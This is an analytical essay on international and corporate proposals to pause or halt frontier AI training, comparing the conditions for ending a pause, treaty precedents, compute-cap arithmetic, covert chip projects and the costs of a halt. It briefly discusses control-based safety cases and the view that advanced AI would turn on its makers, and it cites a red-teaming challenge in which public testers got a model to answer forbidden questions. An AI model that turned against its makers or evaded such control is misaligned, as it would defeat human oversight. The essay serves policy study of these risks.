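The plans with a set length depend less on evidence. Plan A aims for 2040 and assumes that safety research will be ready by then. The length of the hardwired pause is based on an estimate of how long controls on training would work. Governments would need a new political decision to end such a pause early if researchers solved alignment in year four, or to extend it if they had not solved it by year ten.

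The pause that Lifland recommends would depend on diplomacy rather than evidence of safety. American companies would resume work only if talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. The American government would have to judge Chinese intentions by itself, probably under pressure from companies that wanted to resume.

### When the company or its regulator decides

A company that pauses voluntarily sets its own test for resuming, judges the result and announces the end of the pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the November delay, in which he names no test that Anthropic has to pass.

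In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, so the pause "lasts until Anthropic is satisfied". He does find one outside check. In a filing for its stock market listing on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so he believes the company did move something. But the filing is evidence only that a delay happened, not that it did any good.

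Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company could therefore drop its 14-day rule as freely as it adopted it.

Amodei's proposed law would give these decisions to the government. In September Amodei wrote that companies should slow down "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". The law he outlined in November would apply the same test to each model above a capability threshold, but he proposed no threshold values. The law would need no end date, because each new model would face its own stop and decision to resume. The condition for resuming would be only as strict as the agency, and the companies would press the agency to approve every model.

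Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He has promised that Anthropic would stop if he came to think nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no condition for starting again.

OpenAI's movable limits resemble Amodei's thresholds but don't specify who would judge a company's safeguards. If each company judged its own, the limits would be no firmer than the pauses of 2026.

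### Does MIRI's agreement have an exit plan?

Some supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI has explained how to stop but not how to start again. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes part of this. An article on how AI development could eventually continue was considered for the book's draft treaty, but left out because agreeing on one would be "an extra difficult step". The book expects world leaders to negotiate that separately.

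Defenders of MIRI's later agreement answer that it creates a council with the power to change the rules. Once researchers produced credible safety cases, the council could assess them, and it would know far more by then than anyone writing conditions today. These defenders doubt that Plan A is any more specific. They also think MIRI's supporters want superintelligence eventually, after much more preparation, so they see the two camps as differing mainly over what to do once governments have the race under control.

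Supporters of Plan A reply that if the council began approving development one safety case at a time, it would in effect be running Plan A. They would accept safety cases based on control, meaning evidence that people could prevent a system from doing serious harm even if it was misaligned. They also object that MIRI's agreement would slow the research needed to end the halt. Defenders of the agreement respond that scientists who needed more computing power could apply to the international body, which could provide a data centre for approved experiments.

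The agreement does have a procedure for ending the halt. The technical body can raise the cap on training unless the council vetoes the change, the council can amend the articles by consensus, and it must hold a review conference every three years. But nothing in that procedure produces the evidence the council would need. Researchers could study existing models for as long as they liked and learn a good deal, but a long record with the models of 2026 might not persuade a cautious government to allow much stronger ones. So the complaint about research is more serious than the complaint about missing conditions.

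MIRI's two drafts also differ in how easily governments could end the halt. In the book's draft, any country could block an amendment, but the fifteen-member council could change the training cap by a majority of members present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so six countries could raise the cap. Opponents could argue that a very large increase changed the treaty's purpose and so required an amendment, but a series of moderate increases would be harder to challenge. Scher and colleagues' later agreement gives the United States and China a veto each.

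### Finke's comparison of exit conditions

The most detailed study of how a halt might end is *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), by Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap like MIRI's. A few countries outside the agreement might eventually build frontier AI, and no signatory can switch off another's chips, so signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations.

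Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise the cap when governments meet them, from termination conditions, which end the agreement for good. He treats termination as a kind of relaxation, because a high enough cap no longer restricts anyone. He expects governments to raise the cap gradually, so they would not have to settle the whole question of safety at once.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

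- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks the real danger. It has to work even if companies try to meet it on paper, or if opponents of AI try to keep the restrictions after they have become unnecessary.
- *Verifiability* is how easily everyone can tell whether the condition is met.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how far a country keeps the freedom to leave if it changes its mind.
- *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

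Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted inspections they would otherwise have resented. He then grades seven kinds of condition.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
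| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to check, but its expiry would not show whether the danger had passed. Developers who expected it to lapse could spend the last years preparing for a jump in capabilities, and lobbyists would know when to press governments not to renew it.

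If a cap keeps models weak, a low incident count over a few years is little evidence of how stronger models would behave. Someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could also cause incidents deliberately. The AI Risk Repository, a database Finke cites, attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it counted in 2025 to malicious actors. Finke gives incident counts a high grade for verifiability, which looks generous because he also notes that it can be hard to tell whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm.

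MIRI's suggested conditions also include a global project. Such a project could slow down for safety without losing a race, but it might become more powerful than any member state, which gives governments a reason not to create it. If the agreement required a particular country to join the project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. By preparedness Finke means safety research and society's ability to cope with the effects of AI, such as cyberattacks and unemployment. Signatories could appoint a council of experts to judge it, but they would have to decide what to ask. One option is to ask how likely a catastrophe is over, say, 25 years with and without the agreement. Finke's wording would end the agreement if it made the world substantially safer, which must be a slip, since that would be the reason to keep it.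 Even with the rule corrected, governments might refuse to be bound by a council that was more or less cautious than they were.

The council could instead assess solutions to a list of problems fixed in advance, as mathematicians do for the Millennium Prize Problems. Finke describes three that it might include:

- Researchers prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements. Many developers consider this intractable.
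- Well-paid testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output.
- Researchers explain a model's outputs completely through an exhaustive list of the concepts it uses.

An experiment he cites shows how the second could mislead. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester found a method that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people got the model to answer all ten within five days. If governments had ended a halt because of the first result, the public test would have proved them wrong.

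Finke leaves the choice of test open. He recommends that the restrictions begin at once and that a new organisation spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to agree to them. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any country could withdraw because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

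This plan suits a subject in which nobody yet knows the right test, but it is risky because the agreement ends after five years unless the parties renew it. A government could resume by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing to renew. Finke suggests a variation in which approval from a chosen group of signatories would be enough. Leaving the countries most eager to resume out of that group would reduce the risk, but those countries probably have the strongest AI industries and would be unlikely to sign on such terms.

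Finke bases the notice period on the threat from countries outside the agreement. If one started building a data centre as large as the cap allowed for, signatories would need time to respond, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A notice period that short would also help a signatory that wanted to race. MIRI's agreement requires twelve months' notice and makes the departing country give up its large chip clusters, while Finke's recommendation has no such penalty.

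### How earlier treaties ended

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found none that sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses deal with countries that want to leave early. A halt that ended when researchers solved alignment would therefore be new.

The table lists the terms of the arms treaties most similar to an AI halt, taken from the treaties' articles. These terms differ from Finke's account in two places. He gives six months as the notice for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X requires three. He also mentions a 24-year period for the Washington Naval Treaty, whose minimum term under Article XXIII was just under 15 years from signing.

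| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until two years after any party gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision by a majority of parties | Three months | The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
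| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions if both agreed | Six months | It expired in December 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, with at most five more | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The rules for extending an agreement matter as much as its original length. Both governments had to agree to prolong START I, so it lapsed when they did not. New START allowed only one extension, and it expired when relations between the two countries were too poor for them to have a successor ready. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a deadline, but a majority of its parties could decide for everyone, and they made the treaty permanent. A fixed term can thus lead to an indefinite agreement, as long as no single country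 can block the renewal.

The ABM Treaty shows that an "unlimited" duration guarantees little. Either side could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States, saying that the treaty hindered American defences against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with nearly the same clause. Its requirement to hand over hardware, rather than its wording, would discourage a government from leaving.

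North Korea exploited the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the announcement a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country could realistically build frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty, which countries could not leave in its early years. But Japan gave notice of withdrawal at the first opportunity, and that notice ended the limits for every signatory. An AI agreement on the same terms would last only until its least committed member was allowed to leave.

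A treaty with no exit clause could still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all agree, and one party can sometimes withdraw after a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely example would be an outside country about to overtake the signatories in AI. A country that wants a permanent ban can leave out the exit clause, but it can't stop later governments from agreeing to resume AI development.

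Finke's idea of writing the conditions later comes from the ozone treaties. Countries agreed to study the problem in the 1985 Vienna Convention and set binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. He reverses the order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned. Governments would limit training first and spend the following years deciding what would justify lifting the limits.

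### A disputed verdict in year six

Suppose governments and companies adopted each of these stops six years ago. Four out of five alignment specialists now say they know how to align a superintelligence, while the rest expect the methods to fail in systems much more capable than any tested so far. The United States agrees with the majority and wants to resume training, but China agrees with the minority.

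| Stop | In year six | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause of 2023 | Probably over | The minimum passed long ago, though one expert in five may count as a reasonable doubt |
| MIRI's agreement | Continues | China can veto a higher cap |
| The draft in MIRI's book | Could loosen | A council majority can raise the cap, but one country can keep the ban on superintelligence |
| PauseAI's treaty | Probably continues | The specialists' verdict does not settle democratic control |
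| Statement on Superintelligence | Disputed | Nobody has the authority to say whether 80% is a "broad" consensus |
| Pauses by Anthropic and OpenAI | Over | They lasted weeks |
| Law proposed by Anthropic's head | Ends for a model if the American agency agrees | China has no say |
| OpenAI's movable limits | Unclear | Nobody has named a judge |
| Plan A | Continues | The schedule has about four years left, though models keep improving |
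| Hardwired pause | Continues | It has at least four years left, and few training chips remain |
| Pause in the Sanders–Casar bill | Probably over | The department has probably opened |
| Bans by Stop AI and in the Sanders–Casar bill | Continue | Evidence of safety does not end them |
| Finke's agreement | In its two-year extension, or already over | Without a new decision, it ends in year seven at the latest |

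The entry for Finke assumes that the signatories could not agree on conditions in year five. If they had agreed, a condition requiring approval by two-thirds of the expert council would probably be met, and one requiring unanimity would not.

If the two governments disagree about keeping the limits, the more cautious one prevails under MIRI's agreement, because the limits stay unless both want to change them. Finke's limits lapse unless both want to keep them, so there the less cautious government prevails. The United States could still leave MIRI's agreement, but it would have to give a year's notice and surrender the hardware it wanted to use.

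Requiring both governments to agree makes it much less likely that training resumes by mistake. Suppose AI is still too dangerous, and each government independently has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If both must agree, the chance of resuming by mistake is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If either can end the stop alone, it is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. But requiring agreement can also prolong the stop after AI has become safe. If each government then has an 80% chance of recognising this, both will do so only 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, people go without the benefits until a later review.

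Even under the cautious rule, the risk of a mistake grows over a long halt. With a 4% chance of a mistake at each of MIRI's three-yearly reviews, the chance of at least one mistake in ten reviews is about 34% (1 − 0.96¹⁰). All these figures assume independent judgements. Governments that read the same research would often be wrong together, so a second government would add less protection than these figures suggest.

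If the American and Chinese positions were reversed, a cautious American agency could use domestic rules to hold back its own companies while China trained whatever it liked. The exit condition would then no longer depend only on safety. The agency would also have to decide whether to keep waiting while a rival moved ahead, the same question that led Anthropic to weaken its promise.

Finke's gradual increases offer one way out of the deadlock. The two governments could raise MIRI's cap tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, for one closely monitored run without first settling whether alignment is solved. The dissenting experts would say beforehand which failures they expected, and both governments would agree to restore the old cap if any of them occurred. The step might be larger than it sounds. If methods had improved threefold a year for six years despite the limits on research, the run would be equivalent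 to about 15 times Grok 4's training compute (10²⁵ × 3⁶ ÷ 5 × 10²⁶), so China could reasonably ask for a smaller first step.

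## Whether a long halt could be agreed, hold and be worth its cost

An exit condition is useful only if the halt lasts until someone can meet the condition. The AI Futures Project doubts that a full halt would last that long, which is a large part of why it recommends Plan A, under which AI development continues slowly.

### How long a shutdown might last

The project's own version of a full halt, Plan S, would stop frontier AI research worldwide by 2030. Existing data centres would stay open and people would keep using existing models, but nobody could start a large training run or work on better training methods. The United States and China would place auditors in each other's facilities and track every advanced chip. In the scenario, AI progress slows at least tenfold, and computer scientists come to see work on more powerful algorithms much as biologists see human cloning.

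According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by thezvi, the project's staff consider Plan S simpler than Plan A and harder to get wrong, but they don't recommend it because they think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. They think it could plausibly collapse within a decade, and countries might then restart better prepared than before, in the middle of a war, or with a large stock of chips ready for training. If the shutdown held, they suspect governments would eventually have to follow something like Plan A anyway.

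Part of their pessimism comes from wargames, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. One of Plan A's authors says that long-lasting deals often break down in these games, and gives this as the main reason for not wanting to wait thirty years. The author did not say how many games they had played or why the deals broke down. Wargames can reveal weaknesses in a plan, but they are poor evidence of how often real governments would abandon one. The author thinks governments could make a deal harder to leave, and strongly supports doing so.

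Scott Alexander gives four reasons for not waiting too long in Astral Codex Ten:

- Arms control agreements fall apart. The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years.
- Some chips would stay hidden, and a secret project could eventually use them to build dangerous AI.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving. Once someone can train a dangerous model on the hardware of a university laboratory, inspectors can no longer rule out cheating.
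- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while people wait, and advanced AI might have reduced them.

He concludes that a delay should last decades at most. Only the first reason concerns politics, and a simple calculation shows how stable a deal would have to be. If the chance of collapse is the same every year, it must be no higher than 6.7% for the deal to have even odds of lasting ten years, and no higher than 2.3% for thirty years. At a 5% risk each year, a deal would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 21% chance of lasting thirty.

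A halt's collapse would do more damage if chips had piled up during it, as *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the race might then restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. MIRI's agreement has a milder form of the same problem, because it lets supervised factories go on making AI chips. To keep a failed halt from leaving the world worse off, governments would have to limit chip production as well as where the chips went.

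Scher and colleagues are fairly confident about the technical side of their agreement. They believe it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but warn that new AI abilities or new ways of developing AI could weaken it. They also worry that the chip industry will become less concentrated if governments wait, which, like the spread of chips and self-improving AI, could make reliable inspection impossible.

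### How fast better methods would overtake the cap

Improving methods wear down a compute cap even if nobody cheats. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the time until a run at the cap matches a larger run made today is

years = log(size of the larger run ÷ cap) ÷ log *g*

The table applies this to MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The last column uses the LessWrong guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model.

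| Yearly improvement in methods | Matches 10²⁵ FLOP (about GPT-4) | Matches 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | Matches 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 5.7 years | 6.5 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 15 years | 18 years |
| 1.12-fold (a tenth of the threefold pace) | 21 years | 57 years | 65 years |

How long the cap would work depends more on the pace of research than on the cap's exact height. Lowering the cap tenfold would add about two years if methods kept improving threefold a year, while slowing research to a tenth of that pace would add about fifty. The cap would keep models below Grok 4's level for thirty years only if methods improved by no more than about 23% a year.

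Governments could instead keep lowering the cap, as Yudkowsky wanted. To cancel out a threefold yearly improvement, they would have to cut the cap to a third of its level every year. After a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, below which MIRI's agreement lets anyone train a model without reporting it. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computation in about a week, so inspectors would have to start monitoring groups of chips that small.

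The limit on unmonitored clusters would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s would need about 990 years to repeat Grok 4's training with today's methods. If methods improved threefold each year, after 6.3 years the same chips could train an equally capable model in one year. One reader of the agreement thought a limit of 16 chips was too strict and suggested 64. At the same speed per chip, 64 would take about 25 years to match Grok 4 even if methods became ten times as efficient, but at the threefold rate methods would improve that much in about two years. The reader also argued, more convincingly, that a cluster that small doesn't have enough memory to train a frontier model at all. Better methods would therefore have to shrink the models as well as reduce the arithmetic.

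These calculations assume that methods would keep improving while training runs stayed small. One person who helped produce *AI 2040* doubts this, and would rely mainly on restricting the supply of chips while research continued. This person thinks that such a plan alone would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. With MIRI's cap, that would require methods to improve by only 23% to 51% a year, far below the threefold yearly improvement that Barnett gives as the low end of current estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this view some support, since it found that many past gains depended on scale. But nobody has observed how quickly researchers improve their methods when they can't run large experiments, and a plan that relies on slow progress could fail within a few years.

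### Limits on research

MIRI would restrict research as well as training because of the uncertainty about methods. Some safety researchers think the most dangerous discoveries will come from small experiments that anyone can run and publish. One argues that once somebody found a fundamentally better approach to AI, tens of thousands of groups might be able to train superintelligence. Controls on large data centres wouldn't stop them. An earlier discovery spread freely when Google researchers published the design of the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it.

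The hard part is deciding what to ban. MIRI's agreement leaves this largely to its technical body, and one person who worked on the agreement has admitted that the team lacks good answers about the details. A critic of Plan A gives a hypothetical example of what regulators would face. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics begin to think the model has also become smarter, though it scores no better on standard tests. Their emails reach an American agency that is also handling complaints about biased European models and a floating data centre that harms fish.

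MIRI's whitelist of training methods would help somewhat, because the agency could keep a new method out of monitored runs without proving it was dangerous. But the whitelist would not stop someone from publishing the idea.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban on research can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. The convention had no inspectors. MIRI's agreement would have many, but inspectors are much better at finding large data centres than a few dozen scientists with a new idea. The research limits would probably slow progress a great deal by removing money, publication and careers from the field, but they would be much less reliable against a government determined to cheat.

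Supporters of Plan A mainly object that these limits would also slow alignment research. A halt would give researchers more time but hold back most of the other things they benefit from, such as more capable models to experiment on, AI assistants, plenty of computing power, money and talented people. If alignment turned out to be fairly easy, the restrictions might delay a solution that researchers would otherwise have found within a few years.

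The special permissions that defenders of the agreement propose would work for experiments that scientists can describe in advance and that only need more chips. They would work less well for exploratory research, because researchers often don't think of the most useful experiments on a stronger model until they have it. MIRI's position still makes sense if alignment is very hard, since models capable of helping much would then also be dangerous. The disagreement over research limits is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is.

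### Hidden projects and dismantled factories

The AI Futures Project worries more about hidden chips under a full halt than under Plan A. In one branch of its scenario, a covert Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million in early 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research. The covert project therefore has about 1/200 as much computing power as the world uses for AI research. The group estimates that the covert project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

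The pause in the scenario begins only about a year before superintelligence, but that year of work assumes all the world's research chips. A covert project would have a tiny fraction of them and would need an estimated little over a decade. If progress were proportional to computing power, it would take 200 years, so the estimate assumes that the project would gain a lot from other sources, such as better methods. Legal projects also keep improving under Plan A, so a covert project would have to catch up with advancing models. Under a full halt, legal models would stay where they are, and even a slow covert project would eventually overtake them.

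Some people who prefer a shutdown would answer this by dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many existing AI chips, the most advanced factories, the machines that print the finest circuits, and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also disperse the engineering teams so that nobody could quickly rebuild the industry. Inspectors would then only need to watch for new factories, which should be much easier than watching for new ideas. A broader version would also stop production of older chipmaking machines, buy back existing chips, and let the rest wear out. Its proposer thinks this would return new computers to roughly the level of 2005.

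The hardwired pause would also reduce the number of chips that can train models, but factories would keep making replacement chips that run approved models. Dismantling the factories would reduce the danger of a sudden race if the halt collapsed, because rebuilding them would take years. It would also cost much more, because the broad version would affect phones, cars and hospitals as well as AI.

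One supporter of Plan A thought dismantling the chip industry might be as good or better, but worried that it would give a covert project an advantage. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when everyone else has millions, but it might be the most powerful in the world if everyone else has given theirs up. The supporter imagined negotiations dragging on until 2040 while the hidden project made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and came within a few years of fully automating AI research.

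Improving methods by a factor of 10 to 100 in ten years takes gains of 26% to 58% a year, which is modest by current standards, so the danger is plausible. But the chips would be hard to hide for that long. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 H100s in one place, so the project would have to spread them over many sites, and the connections between sites would slow training. The hidden chips would also wear out, and no factory would be making replacements. Ten years of secret, continuous use would probably leave the project with far fewer working chips than it started with.

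### Benefits people would give up

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean forgoing beneficial AI. Existing systems would still be available, however. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo believes that AI frozen at its July 2026 level would still, over about twenty years, change the world as much as the internet did. Many businesses have barely begun to use the models they already have.

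The larger loss from a long halt would be the benefits that more capable systems might have brought. Alexander describes attempts to prevent technological progress as historically one of the worst bets people can make, because even small amounts of prevention cause avoidable poverty and death. He supports Plan A partly because it keeps most of the benefits, and Kokotajlo made a similar point when he told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers". In Plan A's scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and cures for many diseases arrive well before 2040. No one could promise the same gains under a full halt.

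Supporters of a long halt answer that AI's benefits are worth little if the technology kills everyone. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. They point out that societies accept strict rules in fields such as the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is the best possible case, but had a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people. That risk equals 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of ordinary deaths. By this rough calculation, a halt that removed the whole risk would be worth up to 13 years of waiting, and one that halved the risk would be worth up to about seven. If superintelligence would prevent only half of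 deaths, these limits would double.

These figures count only people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer halt, because extinction would prevent them from living. Anyone who thinks the risk is 1% would accept at most 16 months on the same assumptions. So the case for a halt of several decades depends on believing that the risk is high, that superintelligence would bring much smaller benefits than its supporters expect, or that future people matter a great deal.

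### Surveillance and concentrated power

Inspecting the world's computers would give governments new powers, and some people fear that controls on computing power would lead to an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", and that inspections might leak secrets. They think the current path is riskier, since governments or companies with very powerful AI could use it for mass surveillance, propaganda and repression.

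Kokotajlo's comparison with nuclear weapons supports limits on superintelligence. A president can't use nuclear missiles to become a dictator at home, because threatening to bomb voters would be absurd. Superintelligence would help in domestic politics as much as in war, so Americans have a reason to want limits on it that they never had with missiles. That is a reason not to build superintelligence, but it doesn't remove the danger of inspections. A government with the power to search for AI research could use that power against scientists it dislikes for other reasons.

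Surveillance would also change over time. At first, inspectors could concentrate on large data centres owned by a few companies, and most people would never meet an inspector. Alexander warns that once ordinary laboratory hardware can train dangerous models, stopping progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian, or a general slowdown of the economy. By the arithmetic above, hardware could reach that point in less than ten years if methods kept improving threefold a year. Successful limits on research would delay this, but they are among the most intrusive parts of the plan. It is therefore fairest to compare a halt that strictly controls some researchers now with one that strictly controls many computer owners later.

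thezvi's reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that people who deal with large dangers often have to accept real costs, and that critics should suggest less intrusive ways to do it. A government could do a good deal here by setting limits on the inspectors themselves, for example by forbidding them to pass what they find to the police unless it concerns AI. Such a rule would be easier to enforce in some countries than in others.

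### The American lead

Under an agreement, the United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Alexander expects this to attract China, which would trade a race it is losing for an enforced tie. Losing the lead also makes the deal harder to sell in Washington.

The loss matters more if a superintelligence built in China would be much worse than one built in a democracy. One Plan A author thinks it would be worse, but would still make concessions to China to improve the chances that AI is aligned. People who think alignment will be easy have less reason to make those concessions, because they expect whoever wins the race to control what they build. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the lead is only about six months, so the United States would be giving up an advantage that might not last long anyway.

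Kokotajlo cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for a leading power restraining itself to get a deal. He thinks the case for restraint is stronger with AI. A country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, but he thinks very advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. He also points to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated closely even as the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project. That cooperation depended on a common enemy that both governments could see, and many officials don't yet see AI as a common enemy.

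### Reaching an agreement

The main obstacle is political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist for their agreement. At the United Nations in September 2026, world leaders called for "pacing", but President Trump promised to encourage superintelligence. By that autumn, neither the United States nor China had slowed AI through regulation.

The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the Senate. A president can also make an agreement with another government without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty, which makes the agreement easier to reach but also easier to abandon. President Obama handled the Iran nuclear deal this way, and Trump left it in 2018. A member of MIRI's team calls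 its choice of the word "agreement" instead of "treaty" mostly rhetorical, but in the United States the legal form could decide whether a halt outlasted the president who signed it.

Many people also reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. thezvi calls this the strongest and loudest objection to Plan A, and says that anyone who holds this view should oppose such plans. He quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who expect superintelligence to be nearly all-powerful and people like himself who don't. A treaty can't resolve this disagreement, though dangerous incidents might.

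MIRI therefore presents its agreement as the last in a series of stages that build up gradually from the present situation, or the last before development resumes. It wants a text ready for when world leaders become alarmed enough to use it. Alexander makes the same case for Plan A by citing Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens during crises, when people adopt whatever plausible plan is available.

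Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In the meantime, he suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers. Each of these measures would make a halt easier to enforce without committing a government to one.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. A full halt seems even less likely, since AI companies would fight it harder. But some of its supporters argue that a country that had already tracked its chips and accepted foreign inspectors would need only two or three more steps to stop training. A full halt might also appeal more to people who dislike the technology, because Plan A would automate much of the economy. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but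 thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown, which he thinks has a better chance.

The two camps can therefore support the same first steps, and both have reason to want them soon. thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election and a bold plan to follow in 2029. If training methods improve threefold a year until then, a training run at MIRI's cap in January 2029 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with ten times as much compute today. The cap would then have to be about 10²³ FLOP to be as strict as MIRI intended.
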